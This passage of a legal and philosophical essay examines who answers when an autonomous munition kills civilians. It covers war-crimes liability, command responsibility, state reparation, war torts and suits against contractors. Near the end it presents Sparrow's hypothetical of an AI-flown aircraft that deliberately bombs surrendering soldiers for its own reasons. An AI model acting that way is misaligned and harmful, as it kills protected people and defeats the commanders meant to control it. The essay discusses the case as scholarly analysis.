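Courts can also infer a guilty mind from the choice of weapon. In May 1995, the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić ordered rockets with cluster warheads fired at Zagreb, killing seven people. The Yugoslavia tribunal found that the rockets could not hit specific targets at that range, and that Martić knew what they would do to a crowded city. It convicted him of attacking civilians, although he claimed to have been aiming at military targets. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against a commander who sent munitions into a town when they were known to wander. The reasoning would be less useful against a commander who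 had good grounds to expect the munitions to stay over a battlefield.

Recklessness is not enough for the protocol's grave breach of launching an indiscriminate attack, which requires knowledge that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. A national court may also have to use the stricter Rome Statute definitions if its parliament has adopted them.

National offences can cover carelessness too. Under American military law, negligent homicide requires only a lack of reasonable care that causes an unlawful death. A service member commits dereliction of duty by neglecting a duty they knew or should have known about. The charge doesn't require a death, so a prosecutor could bring it even if gunners had shot the munition down over an empty field. These offences carry lighter penalties than war crimes, and some victims' families will feel that "dereliction" is an inadequate name for what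 happened.

Convictions are not easy to get. In April 1994, two American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. The Air Force charged one of the pilots with negligent homicide but dropped the case before trial. It also court-martialled an officer who had been aboard a radar aircraft for dereliction of duty, and the jury acquitted him.

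### Whether a munition can be a subordinate

Command responsibility seems a promising way to close this gap, because a commander can be guilty without intending a crime. Justice in Conflict traces the modern doctrine to 1945, when an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who had committed atrocities in the Philippines. States later wrote versions of the doctrine into Article 86 of Additional Protocol I and Article 28 of the Rome Statute.

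Under Article 28, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if three further conditions hold. The crimes must result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. The commander must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the competent authorities. Heller describes "should have known" as a negligence standard. Civilian superiors have more protection because they are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

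In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020), Buchan and Tsagourias make the main case for applying command responsibility to machines. They argue that a commander's control over an autonomous weapon resembles control over soldiers, because the commander can withdraw or replace the weapon and limit its targets and where and when it operates. They are also among the few scholars who think such a weapon could have the mental state a crime requires.

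Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that being able to withdraw an autonomous weapon or restrict where it fires doesn't make it a subordinate, since commanders can do the same with a howitzer. She reviews the ten signs of effective control that ICC judges listed when they tried Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader who was acquitted on appeal in 2018. Some of these, such as the power to promote or discipline members of the force and representing an ideology they share, make sense only for people. Commanders also rely on soldiers' common sense and fear of punishment, which machines lack. Spadaro mentions a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator, but she rightly holds that this perception doesn't affect the machine's legal status.

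Spadaro's reading of the current law is better. Article 28 concerns crimes, and a machine without intentions cannot commit one. Extending the article to cover machines would also be hard to reconcile with Article 22, which forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy and requires judges to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

A more modest proposal, which Heller accepts, uses the doctrine to hold commanders responsible for crimes by the people who prepare and operate the weapon. If a technician deliberately programmed a munition to hit a market, the technician's commander could be liable for failing to prevent or punish the crime, just as if the technician had used a rifle. The prosecutor may not need to identify the technician. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2006, in the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, that it is enough to prove the culprit belonged to a group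 under the commander's control. But its appeal judges acquitted Orić two years later, partly because the trial court had not established that his subordinate was criminally responsible.

Under this version of the doctrine, negligence is enough to make a commander liable, but only if a subordinate has committed a complete crime. If a tired technician typed 60 minutes instead of 30, the mistake is probably not a war crime, in which case the commander is not liable under command responsibility.

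The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) illustrates how easily the two positions are confused. It argues that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later argues that the doctrine can make commanders liable for deploying a weapon with foreseeable and serious defects. Such a commander may well deserve a criminal charge, but the charge would have to concern the commander's own decision to launch, since no subordinate has committed a crime.

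The doctrine of command responsibility can still help with writing rules. *Command Responsibility* (2021) uses it as a model for defining meaningful human control, and Spadaro thinks it helps clarify what a superior must do to prevent war crimes. An army could borrow the idea that commanders must find out what a weapon is likely to do, and could punish neglect of that duty as a separate offence.

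### Human Rights Watch, Heller and Bo

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that fully autonomous weapons, which nobody supervises, would kill people without anyone being criminally responsible. The robot has no intentions and cannot experience punishment. The person who deployed it would be directly responsible only if they intended a crime. Command responsibility would fail because a robot commits no crime and cannot be punished, and its commander may have no warning of what it will do. Nobody can effectively control a robot that has lost its communications link or acts too fast for a human to intervene.

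If a soldier murders a civilian and the commander had no reason to expect it, a court can still convict the soldier. Human Rights Watch argues that if a robot kills the civilian in the same circumstances, there is nobody to convict. It calls the time before commanders have notice of the problem an "accountability-free period", in which a robot could kill repeatedly without any human having a duty to stop it.

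Some of this is too pessimistic. Under Article 30, a person can intend deaths without wanting them, if they know the deaths will follow. Human Rights Watch also assumes that commanders are safe from liability until they receive alarming information, which was roughly the Yugoslavia tribunal's test. The "should have known" standard in Article 28 is more demanding and may require commanders to seek out that information. The organisation asks whether a wrongful attack by one robot would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. It should if the robots run the same software, so the gap in accountability need last only until the army circulates a report of the incident. Although Human Rights Watch discusses negligence mainly as a matter for civil courts, soldiers can also face criminal charges for it under national law. But none of this solves the problem that the robot itself commits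 no crime.

Heller concedes that autonomous weapons will sometimes commit unlawful killings for which no one is criminally responsible. He denies that this is a reason to ban them, because human soldiers also escape conviction for accidents and honest mistakes. For example, wind may carry bombs into a neighbourhood, or dozens of civilians may arrive at an ammunition depot while a missile is in the air. He thinks an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap for human soldiers.

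He also thinks critics exaggerate how hard it is to find a culprit among so many programmers, officials and officers. A prosecutor needs only one person with a guilty mind, and a larger group makes it more likely that somebody knew about the defect. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly claim not to have known the risk.

Soldiers often escape prosecution. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building the Taliban had seized, and killed at least 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges. It argued that the attack was not a war crime because the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital.

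Human Rights Watch and Heller partly disagree about what to count. Suppose that soldiers would wrongfully kill ten civilians, four deliberately and six by mistake, and that autonomous weapons would kill five, all by mistake. Courts could punish the soldiers' four murders, so 60% of their wrongful killings would go unpunished. With the weapons, 100% would go unpunished, which is the kind of result that worries Human Rights Watch. But the number of unpunished killings would fall from six to five, and five fewer people would die. If the weapons instead killed eight people by mistake, both the share and the number of unpunished killings would be higher than with soldiers, but two fewer people would die.

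To justify a ban on this ground, Human Rights Watch therefore has to show either that the weapons will make more unpunishable mistakes than soldiers do, or that punishing a culprit matters enough to outweigh some reduction in deaths. It defends punishment as a way to deter crimes and to recognise that someone has wronged the victims. The officers who decide where to send a machine do respond to the threat of prosecution, even though the machine itself has no urge to murder that needs deterring.

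Heller's argument in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) depends on the premise that the weapons won't make more unpunishable mistakes than soldiers. He hasn't established this. He accepts that machines may take decades to match soldiers in close fighting in dense cities, and may never do so, though he is more hopeful about combat in the air and at sea. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, which makes his position much less permissive than it first appears.

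In her response to Heller's 2023 article, Bo rejects the comparison between human and machine errors because she thinks the two are too entangled to separate. People label the data and choose the target profiles, and the software's output then influences officers' decisions. She adds that few statistics exist on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's. Heller replies that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress, and that armies know how accurately soldiers shoot.

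The entanglement of human and mechanical error matters less than Bo suggests for measuring how many people die. An army that kept honest records could compare wrongful deaths on similar missions with and without the weapon, and would not need to decide which kind of error caused each death. But a criminal court needs to know who was at fault, and a count of deaths can't establish that.

Her other argument is stronger. She agrees that soldiers often escape punishment for mistakes but denies that this is inevitable. War crimes law concentrates on intended harm, and states often lack the political will to pursue anything else. If gross carelessness with an ordinary missile goes unpunished, that may be a reason to start punishing it rather than to accept the same carelessness with an autonomous weapon. She expects prosecutors and courts to give more weight to omissions and foreseeable risks.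 Her argument assumes that criminal punishment is appropriate for some unintended killings. Most legal systems already punish some careless drivers who kill, so it would be odd to rule out punishment for everyone who launches a weapon. However, courts cannot apply a new offence to an earlier strike, so any reform would come too late for the six families in the test case.

### Programmers and reviewers

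War crimes require a connection with an armed conflict, and the accused generally has to be aware of the facts that establish the conflict's existence. A programmer may have finished work on a weapon in peacetime, years before the war in which it kills someone, and could hardly have known about that war while writing the code.

This doesn't always protect suppliers, because people can help with a crime before it happens. In 1946, a British military court convicted two men whose company had supplied Zyklon B, the poison gas used at Auschwitz. The prosecution argued that they knew the SS was killing people with it, whereas most weapons engineers know only that some army may one day use their work, perhaps lawfully.

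Heller concludes that a programmer could be convicted of aiding and abetting a war crime in the following case. An autonomous weapon kills a group of policemen because it mistakes their uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated the weapon had no idea this could happen, but the programmer had tested the software and knew it couldn't tell the uniforms apart.

It is doubtful that a programmer who knew of a flaw in a weapon's software could be convicted under the Rome Statute of aiding a crime by the officer who used the weapon. An aider must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and if the officer was innocent, there may be no crime to aid. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the programmer committed the crime through the officer, since Article 25 allows this even when the other person is not criminally responsible. The programmer would still need intent and knowledge,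 however, and could know that the software confuses two uniforms without knowing that the weapon will kill policemen on a battlefield.

Bo cites Gaeta's suggestion that individual officials who review weapons could also be criminally responsible for a serious failure to carry out an Article 36 review, if the duty applies to individuals as well as states. That condition is doubtful, because the article places the duty on states.

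In the test case, an engineer who knew that the shut-off failed without a link and hid this from the army would be easier to prosecute than the commander. A charge of manslaughter or fraud under national law would fit better than a war crimes charge, because the prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the engineer foresaw a particular attack.

### The commander, unaware and then warned

In the first version, nobody told the brigade commander that the trials had not included jamming. The commander saw a record of 300 clean engagements and a signed approval. In the second version, a test officer wrote to the commander the day before the launch to warn of this, and added that nobody knew whether a munition without a link would still stop at minute 30 or stay inside the square. The commander read the letter, expected the enemy to use jammers, and launched anyway.

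| Charge | Unaware | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians, under the Rome Statute | Fails | Almost certainly fails |
| Disproportionate attack, under the Rome Statute | Fails | Almost certainly fails |
| Wilful attack on civilians, where recklessness is enough | Fails | Arguable |
| Command responsibility | Fails | Fails, unless a subordinate committed a crime |
| Negligent homicide | Weak | Survives |
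| Dereliction of duty | Depends on what the commander had to check | Survives |

A commander who did not know that jamming could affect the weapon has a good defence to negligent homicide, because officers have to be able to rely on official approvals. The prosecutor could reply that any competent officer would have asked about jamming. Dereliction is a better charge if the army's rules required the commander to read the test record. If the rules did not require this, the officials who approved the weapon without realistic tests are more suitable defendants, because checking the tests was their job.

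The written warning matters less under the Rome Statute than one might expect, because the commander learned from it only that the risk was unknown, not that civilians would die. Even a warning that one munition in five would escape might not be enough to prove that the commander knew civilians would die, since an escaped munition could land in an empty field.

To establish recklessness, the prosecutor would have to prove that the commander recognised a real danger to civilians and accepted it. Launching beside a crowded town when an empty valley was available would look reckless, whereas cutting the flight time and posting a radar crew to watch the boundary would suggest that the commander was trying to prevent the danger. The prosecutor would also have to persuade the court that a strike outside the square was an attack on civilians. The charge could easily fail because this commander,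 unlike Martić, did not fire at a city.

A charge of negligent homicide is still available because the letter described the failure that may have killed the six people. The prosecutor still has to show that the munition overran because it lost its link. The commander may also argue that soldiers under attack needed the munitions immediately, which could make the risk reasonable. A dereliction charge doesn't require proof of what caused the deaths, but it does require a specific duty, such as an order not to launch untested weapons into jamming.

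The operators have no case to answer for failing to stop the munition, because their link to it had been cut. If one of them saw it on radar at minute 31 and told nobody, that person might be charged with dereliction of duty.

Commanders have a reason not to ask about tests, because a letter in the file makes a conviction more likely. Requiring the page a commander signs for each launch to list the known testing gaps would remove much of that incentive, because a commander who avoided reading it would be guilty of dereliction.

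## Making states and manufacturers pay

Even if a court convicted the brigade commander, the six families would probably get little money from it. Criminal trials exist mainly to punish, and war criminals are rarely rich. *The Case for War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) gives the example of Ahmad al-Mahdi, whom the ICC ordered to pay reparations for destroying shrines in Timbuktu. He didn't have the money, so a fund that relies largely on voluntary contributions had to pay instead.

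The state that launched the munition and the company that built it can both afford to pay. The families' claims against them don't require a guilty individual but face other obstacles.

### Attribution

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The state then owes full reparation.

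Attributing an army's conduct to its state is usually simple. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, and armed forces are state organs. Under Article 7, this applies even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they are acting in their official capacity. The state would therefore be responsible for the launch even if the brigade commander had ordered it against a general's instructions.

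Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute in March 2026, argues that it is hard to attribute an action to a state when an autonomous weapon acts unpredictably and without specific human direction. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to disagree, which is that an army is part of the state, so nobody has to prove that the state controlled each of its actions. Specific direction matters under Article 8, which covers private groups acting under a state's direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied a demanding test to such groups in its Nicaragua judgment, where even financing and equipping rebels and selecting their targets did not make the United States answerable for everything they did.

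Malik and colleagues therefore base responsibility on the organ's decision to authorise the weapon. They write about cyber weapons and mainly propose that governments notify legislatures of such decisions, but the argument works equally well for a munition. The soldiers are the organ, and launching the munition is their conduct. If a state is responsible even for a soldier who disobeys orders, it can hardly avoid responsibility because a timer failed.

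Attribution is harder if an army gives its munitions to an allied militia, because Article 8 then applies. If an enemy seizes a munition in flight and steers it into a market, the attack is attributed to the enemy, and the launching state is responsible only for its own weak security. It may also be unclear whose weapon was used. Malik and colleagues looked at three well-known cyber operations and found no public record identifying the commander who authorised any of them. But a claim against a state doesn't need to name the commander if the evidence identifies the army.

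### Breach

The commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent or carelessness, so whether fault matters depends on the specific rule. Much of humanitarian law requires only reasonable conduct. If commanders do everything feasible to verify a target and expect no excessive harm, the state may not have broken the law, even if civilians die.

In September 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan called in an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz. An informant had reported that only insurgents were there, but the strike killed dozens of civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims by the victims' relatives in 2016. It held that German rules on compensation for official wrongdoing did not cover the army's operations abroad. It also held that the colonel had in any case not breached his duties, because he had used the reconnaissance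 available to him.

Crootof explains that humanitarian law excuses an attacker's mistake only if it was honest and objectively reasonable, but many mistakes in war pass this test. According to the American military's Law of War Manual, which she quotes, poor military judgment is not by itself a failure to take precautions. A weapons review doesn't help much either, because it assesses whether an army can use the weapon lawfully, without setting a fixed safety standard.

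In the test case, the best argument for a breach is that the army failed to take feasible precautions when it launched munitions into an area where jamming was likely without knowing how they would behave. The army's lawyers might reply that the commander had a clean trial record and a signed approval. That defends the commander better than the state, because the officials who approved the weapon are also part of the state, and they had the test record. A state shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by keeping the information in one office and making the decision in another. But the law is unsettled on how far a court may combine what different officials knew. The same problem would arise in a claim over the school in Minab, where one analyst's observations never reached the targeting database.

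In *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, Kuwali accepts that a state is responsible for its army's attacks even when machines carry them out. He suggests that liability may in practice depend on whether the state reviewed the weapon lawfully, supervised it and used it within predictable limits. These are all questions about breach, and the missing jamming trials would count against the state on at least lawful review and predictable use.

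The result may also depend on who bears the burden of proof. In 2022, a district court in The Hague ruled that Dutch forces had acted unlawfully in 2007 when they bombed a walled compound in Chora, Afghanistan. The Dutch state had not adequately explained why it considered the compound a military target. A state that bears the burden can lose if it keeps its evidence secret, whereas families who have to prove a breach may never see the evidence they need.

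### Who receives reparation

Reparation can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or giving what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an apology. Since the dead cannot be restored, their families need compensation and satisfaction. But under the law of state responsibility, the claim generally belongs to their government. Crootof points out that governments often have political reasons not to claim, regularly sign away their citizens' claims in peace treaties, and don't have to pass on any money they receive. The families can't go to the International Court of Justice themselves, because it hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

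Governments sometimes pay for fatal mistakes. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the highly automated Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner that the crew had mistaken for a fighter. All 290 people on board died. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States admitted no fault but agreed to pay victims' families $61.8 million, with $300,000 for each victim who had earned wages and $150,000 for each who had not. The families waited more than seven years for the settlement, even though their government was willing to sue for them.

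### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong, such as causing a car accident through carelessness, for which a court can order compensation. Crootof, a law professor, proposes that states create an equivalent for war. She first argued that a state that deploys an autonomous weapon should pay whenever the weapon seriously violates humanitarian law, even if no one was careless. In *War Torts*, she extended the idea to civilian harm from armed conflict in general, including harm from lawful attacks.

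She argues for strict liability, or liability without fault, partly because fault is hard to prove. To prove carelessness, the families would have to find out who among many engineers and officers made the mistake, by examining code they probably can't see. Under strict liability, they need to prove only that the weapon caused the harm. A fault-based rule also leaves victims uncompensated for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, even though the state chose to take the risk.

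The other part of the argument concerns how often armies use the weapons. Under a fault rule, an army that takes reasonable care pays nothing, however many munitions it launches, whereas under strict liability every launch adds to what it can expect to pay.

The size of the payments affects whether a state would save money by funding more trials. Suppose that 1% of munitions make a wrongful attack, which is the ceiling from the maker's trials, and that each such attack kills six people. A launch of 40 munitions would then cause 2.4 deaths on average. At $250,000 per death, the state would expect to pay $600,000 per launch, or $15,000 per munition. If $5 million of extra trials could remove the danger, they would pay for themselves by the ninth launch. At $6,000 per death, which is what American forces paid after their attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the trials would take nearly 350 launches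 to pay for themselves.

Crootof suggests that a war torts institution could be a court, a compensation fund or a mixture of the two. Under one mixed design, families could choose between a fairly quick payment from the fund and a lawsuit, through which they might learn more about what happened. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) covers further design choices, including who may claim, how much harm a claim requires and what defences a state should have.

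The most obvious objection is that a country fighting off an invasion would have to pay for civilian deaths from its own lawful strikes, which might discourage it from joining the scheme. Crootof's supporters can reply that civilians now bear nearly all the losses these deaths cause. A treaty could also cap payments or require the aggressor to reimburse the defender, although an aggressor is unlikely to pay willingly.

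Her original, narrower proposal would be cheaper, but an army that had to pay for every mistake by an autonomous munition, and not for mistakes with ordinary artillery, might return to artillery even where it killed more civilians. The broader version avoids this because the army pays no matter which weapon it uses.

It is also doubtful that paying compensation changes how an army behaves. The law professor Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that governments respond to votes rather than money, since taxpayers cover the bill. If he is right, the calculation above overstates the incentive to run more trials. Crootof's better reply is that a central claims system would show armies and the public which mistakes keep happening. Human Rights Watch is also concerned that no-fault compensation would help victims but not assign blame. That is true, but a war torts scheme would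 not prevent a prosecution, and families currently tend to get neither compensation nor a prosecution.

False claims are a serious risk, because people can invent victims or exaggerate their losses, and battlefields are hard to inspect. But claims commissions have handled this problem before. The commission that the United Nations set up after Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait received about 2.7 million claims totaling $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion, or about 15% of the amount claimed. Its record is good evidence that a commission can process claims in bulk. However, the money came from oil revenue that the Security Council had forced a defeated Iraq to hand over, so the record is poor evidence that powerful states would agree to pay.

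States have accepted strict liability for some machines. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million under the treaty and other rules, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. But satellites don't often hurt anyone, so states could expect to pay little under the treaty. More than 30 states signed a convention in December 2025 to create a claims commission for Ukraine, but it covers only Russia's war there. Crootof warned in 2022 that one-off bodies like this help politically popular victims and leave out everyone else.

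### Claiming from the army

In practice, the families have to use existing law. Suppose the army and the manufacturer are American and the market is in another country.

If the families sue the United States in their own courts, it will claim immunity, since one state's courts generally can't judge another state's military acts. Italian courts had allowed victims of Nazi war crimes to sue Germany, but the International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that this violated Germany's immunity, even though some of the crimes had taken place in Italy. Some national courts have refused to follow this approach. A family that wins in one of them may still be unable to collect the money, because a foreign government's property is often immune too.

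American courts are not much more promising. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some careless acts by its employees, but it excludes claims arising from the armed forces' combatant activities in time of war and claims arising in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the second exclusion applies whenever the injury happened abroad, even if the carelessness happened in the United States. The families therefore couldn't avoid it by showing that officials in Washington had approved the munition without proper tests.

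The Foreign Claims Act allows military commissions to pay people abroad without a lawsuit. It generally excludes harm from combat, which is one reason many civilian victims get nothing, according to *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability*. But a commission may pay for an accident or malfunction in operating a military aircraft, including its airborne ordnance, if the incident is only indirectly related to combat and happens on the way to or from a combat mission. This exception could matter for autonomous weapons.

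The families could argue that the munition's mission ended at minute 30 and that what followed was a malfunction. The army would reply that a munition searching for targets is still in combat, and that one designed never to come back can't be returning from a mission. The army's reading seems more natural, but the families' argument is reasonable. The commission is part of the military, so the families would be asking the army to decide its own case.

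If all this fails, the army may offer a condolence payment, which it makes voluntarily and without admitting liability. In Iraq, American forces usually paid no more than $2,500 for a death. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, they paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. Payments of this size might cover a funeral but wouldn't replace a parent's income. A 2019 law limits them to people whom the local commander judges friendly to the United States, which could exclude a family living in enemy territory.

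### Suing the maker

The families can also sue the company that built the munition, since state immunity doesn't normally protect private companies. American law recognises three main types of product defect. A manufacturing defect, such as a faulty clock fitted by a worker, would affect only some of the munitions, while a design defect, such as a shut-off that needs a working link, would affect all of them. The third type is an inadequate warning, for example if the maker didn't disclose that it had never tested the munition under jamming.

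The families would have to show what caused the deaths. Abou-Elias and Mauldin's *(AI)mageddon* lists several possible sources of error, including the sensor, the code, the operators' orders and unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole. Mako writes that claimants may be unable to get evidence about a classified design or its training data. Records from the other 39 munitions would help identify the cause if the court could see them.

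Even if a plaintiff proves a defect, the maker has a strong defence. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court created a defence for military contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* traces it to the part of the Federal Tort Claims Act that protects the government's policy choices. Suing the maker over a design the military chose would indirectly challenge the military's choice.

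The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of but the government did not.

| Condition | The families' argument | The maker's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Precise specifications | The army asked for a shut-off at 30 minutes and left the design to the company | Army engineers examined and approved the design of the shut-off |
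| Conformity | The munition was still flying at minute 42 | The army specified a particular timer, and the munition had one |
| Warning | The company knew the shut-off might fail without a link | The army had the full trial record and knew as much as the company did |

Machine learning makes the first condition harder for the company to meet. An army can specify how often a classifier must recognise a truck, but its officials can't meaningfully approve each of the millions of numbers inside a neural network. If they approved only an accuracy target, the families can argue that the company made the detailed design choices itself.

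The third condition covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about. A company that never tests under jamming has nothing to report, so the defence gives it little incentive to run those tests.

In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* to limit military contractors' protection from lawsuits. In 2016, an Afghan employee of a subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield, permanently disabling Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. troops may sue military contractors for their injuries, Supreme Court rules* (2026) reports that the Army's investigation held Fluor primarily responsible. Fritze's *Supreme Court allows soldier injured in Bagram suicide bombing to sue contractor* (2026) recounts Hencely's argument that the company left the bomber unsupervised and let him obtain tools he could use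 to build a bomb.

The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's rule that barred such suits whenever a contractor was integrated into combat activities under military command. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense* explains that a contractor is now protected only if the lawsuit challenges a government decision that the contractor merely carried out. Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent that juries would end up judging military decisions made in a war zone. His worry has some basis, because the Army had approved the bomber's employment despite knowing of his Taliban links, and it may be hard to separate the Army's mistakes from Fluor's.

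The ruling doesn't guarantee that foreign civilians can sue over weapons. The law firm FBT Gibbons notes that *Boyle* concerned a contract to buy equipment, whereas Fluor provided services. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the companies behind the Aegis system for design defects, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, partly because nobody owes a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force in wartime. The families in the test case could reply that nobody directed force at the market and, after *Hencely*, that no official had decided to let the munition fly for 42 minutes.

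Contracts can change who pays. An American agency can agree to indemnify a supplier, or cover its losses, against unusually hazardous risks. The families are not parties to that contract, so they keep their right to sue, and the indemnity may make payment more certain. But it weakens the maker's incentive to be careful, since taxpayers bear the loss. Without an indemnity, the maker can buy insurance or charge more for each munition. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will rethink risk and pricing after *Hencely*. Some suppliers also write limits on military use into their contracts, so a maker might try to blame the army for exceeding them.

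### Updates after delivery

The escape hatch in *Boyle* stayed the way the military had approved it, but a munition's software may change every few weeks. For example, ten days before the launch, the maker might send an update that improves target recognition but accidentally makes the shut-off wait for a signal from the operator, which jamming would block.

If army engineers reviewed this change in detail and approved it, the maker can use the defence as before. If the maker installed it without specific approval, the munition no longer matches the specifications the army accepted, and the second condition is probably not met. The reasoning in *Hencely* supports this conclusion, because the maker would not have been carrying out a government decision when it changed the shut-off.

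The maker might answer that the army had agreed in advance to accept all routine updates. That agreement is a government decision to trust the maker, but a court could reasonably find that it doesn't cover a change nobody in the army had examined. No American court appears to have settled this question for a weapon.

Regular updates also make the supplier look less like a seller and more like a service provider, which brings it closer to Fluor's position. They give the supplier new information after delivery. If it learns from another customer that the shut-off fails under jamming but doesn't tell the army, it can no longer claim that it warned the army about every danger it knew of.

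The European Union has written this principle into its general law on defective products. Under a directive that applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, if an update under the maker's control causes a defect, the maker normally can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when it left the factory. Courts may also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. It is unclear how courts would apply these rules to a weapon sold to an army.

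A software update makes less difference to the state's responsibility. The army still launched the munition, so the launch is still attributable to the state. But accepting new software without testing it would be further evidence that the army hadn't taken feasible precautions.

### What the six families could recover

| Route | Who would pay | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim by the families' government | United States | $0.9 million to $1.8 million in total at the rates of the Iranian settlement, if the government claims and passes the money on |
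| Suit in the families' own courts | United States | Immunity probably blocks it |
| Federal Tort Claims Act | United States | Fails because the deaths happened abroad |
| Foreign Claims Act | US military | Probably fails, unless a commission accepts the aircraft exception |
| Condolence payment | US military | About $36,000 in total at the rate paid in Kunduz |
| Suit against the maker | The maker, its insurer or a government that has indemnified it | Possibly millions of dollars if the contractor defence fails, otherwise nothing |
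| War torts | United States | Payment without proof of fault, but no such scheme exists |

The condolence payment is the most likely of these, although the army doesn't have to offer one. The suit against the maker could bring the most money, especially if the maker changed the shut-off without the army's approval. But if the army approved the design in detail and knew about the missing trials, the maker will probably win, and the families will get nothing from years in court.

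Compensation depends heavily on which country the market is in. In 1998, an American military jet on a training flight cut the cable of a ski lift near Cavalese, Italy, and killed 20 people. Their families eventually received about $1.9 million for each victim, more than 300 times what the United States paid for each death in Kunduz. The United States bore three-quarters of the Cavalese cost under a NATO agreement. The agreement's claims rules don't apply to war damage, so the six families couldn't simply rely on it even if the market were in Italy. But an allied government has much more influence in Washington than relatives in a war zone do.

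The families also have only two years to claim under the Foreign Claims Act, and time limits on suits against manufacturers are often similar. If the army keeps its inquiry secret for longer than that, they will have to file without knowing why the munition was still flying.

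## Judging moral blame when no one intended the killing

The six families might receive money even if nobody decides who did wrong. Courts answer that question only in part, because people can do wrong without committing a crime. Some philosophers think that perhaps nobody is to blame when certain machines kill.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that the makers and users of a learning machine can be blameless for the damage it causes, because its behaviour changes over time and is hard to predict. Blaming the machine itself makes little sense either. Matthias relied on an old principle that people are to blame only for what is sufficiently under their control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) illustrates the principle with a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drives responsibly, has the car checked and couldn't have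 foreseen the fault, she isn't to blame for the damage. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate, credits Robert Sparrow with applying the idea of a responsibility gap to weapons.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI that flies the aircraft has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

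1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if typically nobody is morally responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sends it is not responsible either.
4. Nor is the weapon.
5. There is nobody else who could be responsible.
6. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

(Sparrow doesn't state the fifth premise, but the conclusion needs it.)

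He defends the first premise as a matter of respect. If nobody answers for the decision to kill our enemies, he says, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. Another argument is practical, that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying who is responsible.

Programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but Sparrow thinks the killing could happen without any negligence on their part. If they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyer takes on the risk. A machine that learns may also make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander has a similar excuse, since orders influence such a machine without determining what it does.

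Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to involve suffering. An army could destroy the aircraft or give it electric shocks, but this would be punishment only if the aircraft could suffer in a way that might move us to sympathy. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

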